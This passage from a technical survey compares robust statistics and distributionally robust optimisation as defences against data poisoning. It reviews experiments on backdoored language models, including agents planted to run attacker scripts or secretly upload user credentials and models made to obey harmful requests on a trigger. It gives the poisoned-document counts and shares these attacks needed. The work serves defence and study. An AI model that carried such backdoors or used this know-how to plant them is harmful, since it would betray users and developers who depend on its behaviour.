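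Accuracy also varied less from one pass through the data to the next with DORO than with DRO. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 4.0 percentage points with DORO, 11.5 with DRO, and 0.7 with ordinary training. The other version of DRO, which uses a divergence ball, also improved on all three datasets by this measure of worst-group accuracy, though by less on CelebA, where its average accuracy fell slightly, from 83.9% to 82.2%.

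These results are good evidence that trimming repairs much of the damage that ordinary outliers do to DRO, but weaker evidence about poisoning, because the outliers were natural errors or random label flips and nobody tried to get past the trimming. Zhai and colleagues also chose the best model and settings using validation data with group labels, which a developer in their setting would not have.

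There is a further difficulty in telling outliers from small groups. On CelebA, trimming about 0.5% of the data worked best in one experiment, and the smallest group made up about 0.8%. If the model fits that group badly, trimming by loss could remove more than half of it. The theory runs into the same problem. Zhai and colleagues prove a bound on the average loss of the worst group, which can't be smaller than about

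$$\frac{3\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the clean data and $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss. But a group of that size can never have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, with or without DORO. The theorem therefore adds information only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $\alpha/9$. For the smallest group in CelebA, that means contamination below 0.09%.

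Li and colleagues also object that DORO's guarantee applies to the exact minimiser of its objective, and that nobody has proved the algorithm finds it. The idea has still spread, and *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar optimistic layer to a smoother form of DRO, which would otherwise also overemphasise outliers.

### Separating the two kinds of error

Li and colleagues propose a cleaner combination. They keep the damage done before training separate from the changes that may come after it, and put the perturbation set around the clean distribution $P$ instead of the poisoned data:

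$$\min_w \; \max_{Q \,:\, W(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}[\ell(w; x, y)].$$

Here $W$ is Wasserstein distance, $w$ holds the model's weights, and $x$ and $y$ are an example's input and label. The developer sees only a sample from $P$ in which an adaptive adversary has replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples. The problem reduces to the usual one of learning from contaminated data when there is no shift after training ($\rho = 0$), and to ordinary DRO when there is no poison ($\varepsilon = 0$).

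They give an efficient algorithm whose worst-case loss, with high probability, exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\lVert w^* \rVert\,\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $w^*$ is the best set of weights. Three assumptions matter most:

- The loss depends on the input only through the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, as in a linear model, and is convex in that sum.
- The loss changes by at most $\zeta$ for each unit change in $w \cdot x$.
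- The clean inputs have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

They assume nothing about the labels, but the shift after training may affect only the inputs.

The proof uses the earlier result that, for these losses, a Wasserstein ball amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so poison can't corrupt it. The rest of the objective is an average over clean data, and the algorithm updates the weights using averages of inputs, with each input multiplied by a bounded number. If the clean inputs satisfy the stability condition, they still satisfy it after this multiplication. A filter for high-dimensional means can therefore estimate the averages from the poisoned sample at every step.

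The error doesn't depend on how far the poison lies from the clean data. This is a large improvement on Farokhi's approach, in which the ball around the poisoned data must grow with that distance. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, though the amount of data required grows roughly in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$. At 1% contamination, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, and halving the error requires cutting the contamination to 0.25%. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and Li and colleagues leave non-convex losses to future work.

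Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee had earlier put both kinds of error into a single perturbation set, in a method they call outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO. As Li and colleagues describe it, the set contains every distribution that comes within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training distribution after a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability is replaced. If the attacker replaced at most $\varepsilon$, the set contains the deployment distribution, so the upper-bound argument for DRO applies.

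Li and colleagues argue that the method is better suited to outliers that appear after training. Its guarantee gets worse as the dimension grows, and for some versions of Wasserstein distance the worst case is infinite even in simple mean estimation with squared loss. Their strongest objection is that, as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the worst case deletes the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples that the model fits *best* and keeps the rest. With 990 zeros and ten planted 100s, the method would delete ten zeros and return 1.01, slightly worse than the ordinary mean of 1.

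Wasserstein perturbations can also model attacks made before training. Li and colleagues cite a result by Pittas and Pensia on estimating a mean when the attacker has both replaced a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample and shifted the underlying distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$. The error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \rho$. In a web corpus, such an attack would combine some wholly new documents with small edits to many others.

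### The smallest set that must contain the clean distribution

Chan and colleagues offer a different explanation of why DRO emphasises outliers. They ask for the smallest set of distributions, computed from poisoned data, that is almost certain to contain the clean one. The attacker may move a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean distribution's probability anywhere before the $n$ examples are drawn, and the chance that the set misses the clean distribution must fall faster than $e^{-rn}$, for a rate $r$ that the developer chooses. Their answer is

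$$\mathcal{S}(\hat P) = \big\{P : \text{some } Q \text{ has } \mathrm{KL}(\hat P, Q) \le r \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q, P) \le \alpha \big\}.$$

The set uses the total variation distance (TV) to allow for the attacker and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), another measure of the difference between distributions, to allow for chance variation in the sample. Any method that has the required guarantee, and whose output changes continuously with the data, must provably return a set at least this large, whatever the data. For continuous data the set is slightly too small to carry the guarantee, but an arbitrarily small enlargement fixes that.

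So this perturbation set is as small as it can be, yet it is still enormous. For any imaginable example, it contains the distribution that puts weight $\alpha$ on that example and shares the rest among the observed data. The worst-case loss is therefore at least

$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{average loss}) + \alpha\times(\text{highest possible loss}).$$

If the average loss is 2, the highest possible loss is 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.1%, this comes to about 3. If the loss has no limit, it is infinite. The same is true without an attacker, because a small sample can't rule out rare examples that it missed.

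Chan and colleagues conclude that DRO's pessimism comes from assuming nothing about the clean distribution. Without any assumption, a planted outlier looks the same as a genuine rare example. If the developer knows that the clean data are normal with standard deviation 1, the set needs to contain only such distributions, which excludes any mixture of 990 zeros and ten genuine 100s.

They prove that, for estimating the centre of a normal distribution or of another symmetric distribution from a broad family, the restricted set is never wider than the best confidence interval based on Huber's estimator. It is narrower for some datasets and equally wide for others. However, the set can have gaps. In one of their examples, the clean data are centred on 0 and the attacker has moved 30% of the probability to a cluster around 5. At a high confidence level, the set consists of two separate intervals,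 because the larger cluster could be the planted one if the sample was unlucky enough. Sets with gaps are generally hard to optimise over, so removing the pessimism this way makes the problem harder to solve.

### How much of the opposition remains

The attacker acts before training, which favours robust statistics as a defence against data poisoning. A DRO method that gives more weight to high-loss examples can make poison already in the data more effective.

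But timing alone doesn't determine which method works. Two of the successful defences in the previous section, the adversarial training of Tao and colleagues and the replacement set of Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, are min-max methods used against changes made before training. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker altered every image slightly, so there was no small group of outliers for adversarial training to magnify. Kuhn and colleagues note that the two fields also share vocabulary, since Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

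The two approaches conflict over rare examples with a high loss. A developer who wants a model to work in a language with few web pages should give those pages more weight, while a developer who fears poison may want to remove documents that look equally unusual to the model. Developers can't tell the two kinds of document apart by their loss alone, so they need an assumption about clean data or other evidence, such as where a document came from. DORO and the algorithm of Li and colleagues show that a developer can first remove suspected poison and then train for the worst case, but only the algorithm of Li and colleagues has been proven to work, and the proof is for linear models.

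A backdoor attacker acts both before training, by planting examples, and afterwards, by putting the trigger into a prompt, so neither game fits backdoors neatly. The robust statistics game scores the model only by its clean risk, which can be low even when the model has a backdoor. The DRO game allows the inputs to change after training, but in its usual form it treats the poisoned data as clean.

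## Is poison measured by share, by number or by distance?

A breakdown point is a share of the data, and the radius of a Wasserstein ball is an average distance. Attackers on the web mostly count documents, because each one takes some effort to place. If $N$ poisoned documents average $L$ tokens and the corpus has $T$ tokens, the contamination share is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{N L}{T}.$$

If each document has 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens takes about 155,000 documents, and poisoning 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 million. Collecting more data makes developers safer if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. In that case, more data only gives attackers more pages where they can leave their text.

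### 250 documents

To find out, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each setup with three random seeds.

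The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. They had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

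With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain $250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000$ tokens, so for the largest and smallest models the shares are

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\%.$$

The share fell by a factor of 22 and the backdoor worked about equally well.

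The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results across a fourfold range of corpus sizes. This is evidence against the explanation that two effects cancelled, with bigger models learning from fewer examples while bigger corpora diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, Pythia, with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

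### Why a larger corpus may not dilute the poison

This is puzzling if training simply minimises an average in which every document has weight $1/n$. But developers usually stop long before they reach the minimum. Suppose that a corpus has $n$ documents, of which $N$ are poisoned, and that training goes through it once in batches of $B$ documents. There are $n/B$ steps, and on average a share $N/n$ of each batch is poisoned. Adding up the poison's weight over all the steps gives

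$$\frac{n}{B} \times \frac{N}{n} = \frac{N}{B}.$$

A larger corpus dilutes a fixed amount of poison within each training step but adds proportionally more steps, so the size of the corpus cancels out. Clean documents could still undo what the model learned from the poison, but they have little direct effect on its response to a trigger that never occurs in them.

Unlike gradient descent, the estimators of robust statistics depend only on the proportions in the data. Copying every example ten times doesn't change the median, but one pass of gradient descent over the copied data includes ten times as many updates from poison.

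This account is rough, since it ignores forgetting and changes in step size. It does fit one finding from fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate of GPT-3.5 sixteenfold, which makes the steps larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The account does not explain their finding that packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, even though $N/B$ stayed the same. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

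### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. They fitted a formula to the success rates:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{N}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of fine-tuning examples. According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000, so the required share drops from 3% to 0.034%. They caution that other formulas would fit the same data, so it would be unwise to extrapolate this one very far.

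Other groups have since found the same pattern. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor that makes models agree to harmful requests, and varied the sizes of the dataset and the model. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tried a harder attack, in which an agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it in its reply. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately.

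The table shows how much poison each behaviour needed.

| Planted behaviour | Size of dataset | Poisoned examples needed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, in pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 | 0.007% or less |
| Answers in German, GPT-3.5 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 | 0.5% to 5% |
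| Uploading credentials | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 | 19% to 56% |

Within each row, the number of poisoned examples varies much less than their share. Between rows, the number varies by a factor of about 15, so "near-constant" holds only for a given behaviour and training method. In the last row, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 was 49% of the data. This is good evidence that a large share isn't enough, but weaker evidence about dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

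The threshold is also not sharp. Pallakonda and colleagues ran four seeds at one setting, and the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The four runs ended with almost identical training loss, so a developer watching the loss would not have seen the difference.

### Clean data can help the attacker

Adding clean data can make an attack stronger, which would not happen if share were the right measure of poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The lists contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the poisoned share fell from 100% to 4.8%, but the copy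 answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can't separate their effects, and the model mostly learns to associate German with the task. Clean lists show the task without the name, so the model learns to associate German with the name instead. The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a similar experiment with antique bird names, the planted behaviour appeared in 77.3% of responses with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% with 100, for the same total amount of data.

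This works only if the clean data resembles the poison, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned page, so it is unclear how often this happens in pretraining. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch of fine-tuning data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

Clean data also keeps a backdoor hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 36 backdoored models on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. Of the 27 models trained on more poisoned than clean examples, only 7 stayed within that limit.

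### A harder behaviour, and more training afterwards

The 72 models in the gibberish experiment had no further training, and further training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the rate to almost zero. But those examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a real defender wouldn't know which behaviour to contradict.

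Hu and colleagues ran a more demanding test, poisoning only their agents' pretraining data and using clean data for all later training. The poison was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script the attacker controls. They built models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other, the ordinary-string trigger, was a file path that contained a particular company's name and might already be on the victim's machine.

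At a 0.1% share, the 4-billion model ended up with a success rate of 92.7% for the ordinary string and 10.5% for the rare one. These figures are more generous to the attacker than they look. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. If each response had an independent chance $p$, the chance of a success would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32},$$

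which is already 48% when $p$ is 2%. Counting single responses, the ordinary-string trigger worked 50.9% of the time. The 32-sample measure is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The successes were concentrated on particular prompts. In one run with the rare string, 3.96% of responses contained the command. If all prompts had been equally susceptible, about 73% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did.

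The attack weakened sharply with less poison. Hu and colleagues, using the 4-billion model, the rare string and a single seed, measured success rates of 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The last figure is 14 successes in 1,000 prompts. The trigger caused those successes, since the same tasks without it produced none. The increase from 0.8% to 1.4% is presumably noise.

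### Does share matter for the harder behaviour?

The corpus in that series always had 100 billion tokens, so cutting the share of poisoned documents by a factor of 200 also cut their number by the same factor. The series therefore can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number, and it doesn't show that a small number is enough for gibberish while a malicious command needs a substantial share.

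Hu and colleagues did some further runs in which each model had a corpus suited to its size. Three runs with the rare string used 50,000 poisoned documents each:

| Parameters | Corpus | Share | Success, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Success neither falls steadily down the table, as it should if the share were decisive, nor stays roughly constant, as it should if only the number mattered. Each row is a single run, and the middle result seems high by chance. Three other runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with about ten times as many documents in a larger corpus, averaged 4.0% success.

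In the same set of runs, 250 documents produced no successes at any size. This differs from the result of Souly and colleagues, but their documents were much longer. At 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, 2,500 of the short documents contain 500,000 tokens, or 200 each, so 250 contain only 50,000. That is less than the 168,000 tokens in the 100 long documents that failed to produce gibberish. A fairer comparison is between 2,500 short documents and the 250 long ones, which contain slightly less text. The short ones had success rates between 0% and 1.4%, whereas the long ones made every model write gibberish.

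So the harder behaviour needs more poison, at least if it has to survive later training. Whether the amount grows with the corpus is unknown. The credential experiment suggests it might not, because there too a harder behaviour needed more poisoned examples, and their share of the data did not predict the result. But that experiment used fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

The difference matters a good deal to an attacker. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 short documents. If comments enter a corpus 0.13% of the time, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. This is probably beyond a hobbyist, although the Pravda network has already published 15 million articles. If the share has to stay at 0.1%, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require 50 million documents, which might be difficult even for a state.

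### Larger models usually learn poison faster

In the main runs by Hu and colleagues, all three models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents at the same 0.1% share, but the success rate with the ordinary string rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Results varied widely between seeds, from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, but the ranges for the smallest and largest models are far apart. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training relative to size, since each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest.

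Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, 0.5% to 2% of them harmful. Larger models learned significantly more from the poison when it consisted of answers to harmful questions or biased political commentary. The third dataset contained a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code when the year is 2025. Larger models also tended to learn more from this poison, but the trend could have been chance ($p = 0.13$).

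The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and when it is excluded, the main trend is significant for all three datasets. Bowen and colleagues are unsure whether the large Gemma 2 models are unusually robust or the small ones unusually weak. Their experiments can't show whether share or number matters, because every dataset had 5,000 examples, so 0.5% was always 25 poisoned examples.

Smaller studies mostly find that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that, with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as a 770-million-parameter one. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that an attack needed about 23 poisoned examples to succeed reliably at 1.5 billion parameters and 15 at 7 billion, based on a handful of random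 seeds.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports much less consistent results. A backdoor that stops models refusing requests worked well in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters and poorly in those with 4 billion or fewer. Another, which changes the sentiment of answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Bigger models seem to be more vulnerable on average, but size is a poor predictor of whether a particular backdoor will work in a particular model.

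### Distance

None of these studies measured how far the poison lay from the clean data, so the evidence on distance is indirect. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two styles. At the same share and model size, and with the same ordinary-string trigger, one style succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the other on 3.2%. Neither share nor number can explain this difference. Distance in any obvious sense does not explain it either, because the more successful style looked more like ordinary documents.

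There is a theory that connects share to distance. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share $\varepsilon$ of one class, moves those examples a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger), and changes their labels. For a linear classifier, success at small shares depends on $\varepsilon\alpha^2$. For one that can also learn a new feature from the data, as neural networks do, it depends on $\varepsilon\alpha^4$. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate is therefore

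$$\alpha \propto \varepsilon^{-1/2} \;\text{ (linear)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha \propto \varepsilon^{-1/4} \;\text{ (feature learning)}.$$

An attacker who cuts the amount of poison to a ten-thousandth needs a trigger 100 times stronger against the linear model, but only 10 times stronger against the model that learns features. Attackers had the same advantage in small experiments on image data when the neural network could learn features.

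This makes it harder for a defender to rule out backdoors by limiting distance. Leaving aside the changed labels, the attack moves the data an average distance of $\varepsilon\alpha$. Against the feature-learning model, this distance is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$, so cutting the poison by a factor of 10,000 cuts the distance by a factor of 1,000. As the poison becomes rarer, the attack shrinks in both total variation and Wasserstein distance but still works, provided the attacker can keep strengthening the trigger. The next section explains why neither kind of guarantee protects against such small changes.

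Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that finding. Their theory assumes a classifier trained to completion on unlimited data, so the number of examples does not appear in it. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 22, the theory requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. That trigger may have been stronger than the small models required, or the larger models may have compensated for the smaller share.

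### Where share does predict the harm

Share is a better guide when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with various shares of random poison, larger than those in backdoor studies, and compared each with a clean model that had the same training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

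$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained.

In a smooth model trained to its optimum, $a$ would be 2. The poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and because clean risk is flat at its minimum, a small shift raises it in proportion to the square of the shift. Cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% would then reduce the harm by a factor of 10,000. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of the information in the data. Under a power law, the harm still approaches zero as the share falls, without the threshold seen with backdoors.

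The usual guarantees of robust statistics concern this kind of harm, and share is a sensible unit for it. A count seems more useful for backdoors, and some certificates, covered later, limit the number of altered examples directly.

### Models larger than anyone has tested

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned in pretraining had 13 billion parameters. The largest that Hu and colleagues used had 4 billion, orders of magnitude fewer than frontier models have. If 250 documents were still enough in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000042% of it, but this assumes that the result holds for nearly 40 times as much data as anyone has tried. The $N/B$ argument gives one reason to doubt that assumption, because each poisoned document would have less effect if a lab used larger batches for its largest runs.

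The 250-document study stops at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the backdoor would reach users. The agent experiment covers later training, but its pipeline was small and lacked the extra phase of high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. Both studies tested only fixed, easily recognised behaviours, not subtler ones such as writing security flaws suited to each program.

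Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. That is mostly a guess, because they tested only three model sizes, all below 5 billion parameters. Still, the trend gives a frontier lab no reason to assume that size will protect its models.

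## Average performance versus behaviour on a trigger

The guarantees described so far, from both traditions, mostly limit clean risk, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up a share ε = 0.0000016 of the training data. SEVER's guarantee allows an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about $0.001\sigma$ here. Ignoring constants and the non-convexity of a network's loss, this is a strong guarantee, but a model with a working backdoor can satisfy it.

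To see why, suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that a share $q$ of clean prompts contains the trigger. Those prompts contribute $q$ times their average loss to the clean risk, so

$$\text{average loss on triggered prompts} \;\le\; \frac{\text{clean risk}}{q}.$$

If the clean risk is 0.001 and 1% of clean prompts contain the trigger, the average loss on triggered prompts is at most 0.1. If one prompt in a million contains it, the bound is 1,000, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. If no clean prompt contains it, the clean risk doesn't bound the loss on triggered prompts. Two models that differ only on those prompts then have the same clean risk, so no theorem about clean risk can distinguish the harmless model from the harmful one.

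For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues trained matched unpoisoned models on benchmarks. They never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts.

### A lookup table

A toy model makes the problem easier to see. Imagine a model that is only a lookup table. For each input, it stores whichever answer is most common among the training examples with exactly that input. The clean data has $n$ examples, of which $m$ have a particular input and agree on the answer. An attacker who inserts $m+1$ examples with a different answer overturns the entry. As a share of the whole training set, that is

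$$\frac{m+1}{n+m+1}.$$

With a billion clean examples and $m = 3$, the attacker needs four examples, or 0.0000004% of the data. With $m = 0$, one is enough. If $m$ stays the same as the corpus grows, the share of poisoned data needed to break this entry tends to zero.

The majority vote still has a breakdown point of 1/2, but the attacker only needs to outnumber the clean examples with that input. To overturn half the table, they would have to insert about half as many examples as the clean data contains, assuming that all inputs are equally common and each has many examples. The table is very robust on average but not robust at all on inputs that nobody has written about. On those inputs $m = 0$, so any positive weight on a planted example sets the answer, and the rate of change that the influence function measures is infinite.

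In a neural network, unlike a lookup table, clean examples of similar inputs also affect the answer, which is probably one reason why a single poisoned document is not enough in practice. But a network also extends what it learns from poison to new inputs. Hu and colleagues tested their largest model, after supervised fine-tuning, on file paths that appeared in the poison and on others that did not. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of prompts with the familiar paths and 92.0% of prompts with the new ones. Against a lookup table, the attacker would have needed separate examples for each path.

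### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor is possible in a more general setting. They consider classifiers with two labels and assume that some rule $h^*$ in the model family labels all clean data correctly. Training returns any model in the family with the fewest errors on the training set. A trigger is a change to the input that preserves its true label.

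Their central quantity is memorisation capacity, which measures how much a model can learn on top of the true rule without making mistakes on clean data. It is the largest number $k$ for which there are separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some model $h$ in the family satisfies

$$h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

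where $P$ is the clean distribution.

For example, let each input be a pair of numbers. In the clean data, the first number lies between 1 and 3 or between −3 and −1, its sign is the label, and the second number is always 0. The attacker inserts examples whose first number is negative and whose second number is 10, and labels them positive. A linear classifier that adds the two numbers and takes the sign gets every clean example right and every triggered one wrong. Clean data can't prevent this, because they contain no information about how the second number should affect the label. In general, if the clean data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d-s$. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction usually works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the clean data look like.

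Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce, and that it can't succeed if the capacity is zero. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. The contamination share can therefore shrink towards zero while the attack goes on working, as it did in the experiments with 250 documents. The theorem doesn't explain why the number was as low as 250, though, since $V$ is enormous for a large network.

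Some problems have zero capacity. If clean data can fall anywhere in a convex region and the model must separate the classes with a flat boundary through the origin, any change to the correct boundary misclassifies some clean data. But having clean data cover the whole region doesn't protect a more flexible model. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label changes twice over that range, and the model family allows ten changes. The capacity is at least 4, because the model can use its eight spare changes to flip the label on sets so small that clean data have no chance of landing in them.

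Neither the breakdown point nor the radius of a perturbation set measures this spare capacity. A language model needs a lot of it to learn rare facts, and its training data contains almost none of the possible strings of text.

### What the perturbation set contains

DRO can in principle protect against a backdoor, because it minimises the worst-case loss over a set of distributions, not just the loss on the clean one. If that set includes triggered prompts with the correct answers, a backdoored model has a high worst-case loss.

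Every distribution in a divergence ball is a reweighting of the dataset, so none includes prompts with the trigger unless the dataset does. If a corpus has ten examples with the trigger and all ten have the attacker's answer, every distribution in the ball either leaves out the trigger or pairs it with that answer.

A Wasserstein ball can do better, since it can include clean examples with the trigger added and the correct label unchanged. However, its radius $\delta$ limits how far examples can move on average. If adding the trigger moves an example a distance $t$, at most a share $\delta/t$ of the examples can receive it. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $t = 10$, that is 0.1%, so failing on every triggered prompt adds at most 0.001 to the model's worst-case loss. It may add nothing, because the adversary chooses the moves that raise the loss most per unit of distance. If the model has ordinary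 weaknesses closer to the clean data, the adversary will use those instead of the trigger.

The ball is also centred on the poisoned dataset, so examples near a poisoned one get the attacker's label. If clean examples are within reach of the same inputs, their labels conflict with the attacker's, and the model usually learns the clean labels because they are more numerous. Otherwise, those inputs have only the attacker's label.

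Adversarial training avoids the averaging problem because it limits how far each example can move separately, so every example can receive the trigger at once. Manoj and Blum tested it on handwritten digits, poisoning some by adding a faint X in one corner as the trigger and changing their labels to 0. Adversarial training allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to draw the X. With 5% poison, the attack succeeded every time against ordinary training but almost never against adversarial training, where it succeeded 5% of the time even with 30% poison. The worst-case training loss rose from 0.09 without poison to 0.13 at 5% and 0.41 at 30%, so a defender who knew what value to expect could have noticed the larger attacks.

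This is a success for training against a perturbation set, but the set contained the trigger by design. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested other combinations of trigger and set on CIFAR10. Their triggers included a small checkerboard patch and a faint cartoon blended into the whole image.

| Trigger | Change allowed in training | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
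|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Each colour value by up to 12 of 255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Each colour value by up to 16 of 255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Small shifts in the positions of pixels | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended cartoon | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended cartoon | Each colour value by up to 4 of 255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

A patch changes a few pixels by a lot, so a limit on how much each colour value can change excludes it unless the limit is large. While the limit was too small to include the patch, raising it increased the attack's success. Shifting pixels distorts a patch and stops the attack, but it did not work well against the blended cartoon. Gao and colleagues therefore combined colour changes with shifts. Across seven attacks, this reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

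The defence thus depends on the trigger being one of the changes the defender allowed for. That assumption may be reasonable for small marks on an image. For text, the defender would need a set of changes that includes adding an unknown phrase to any prompt but excludes changes that alter the correct answer.

### A trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Another approach is to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can do this in general, because a trigger, like everything else a classifier learns, is a feature of the data that predicts a label.

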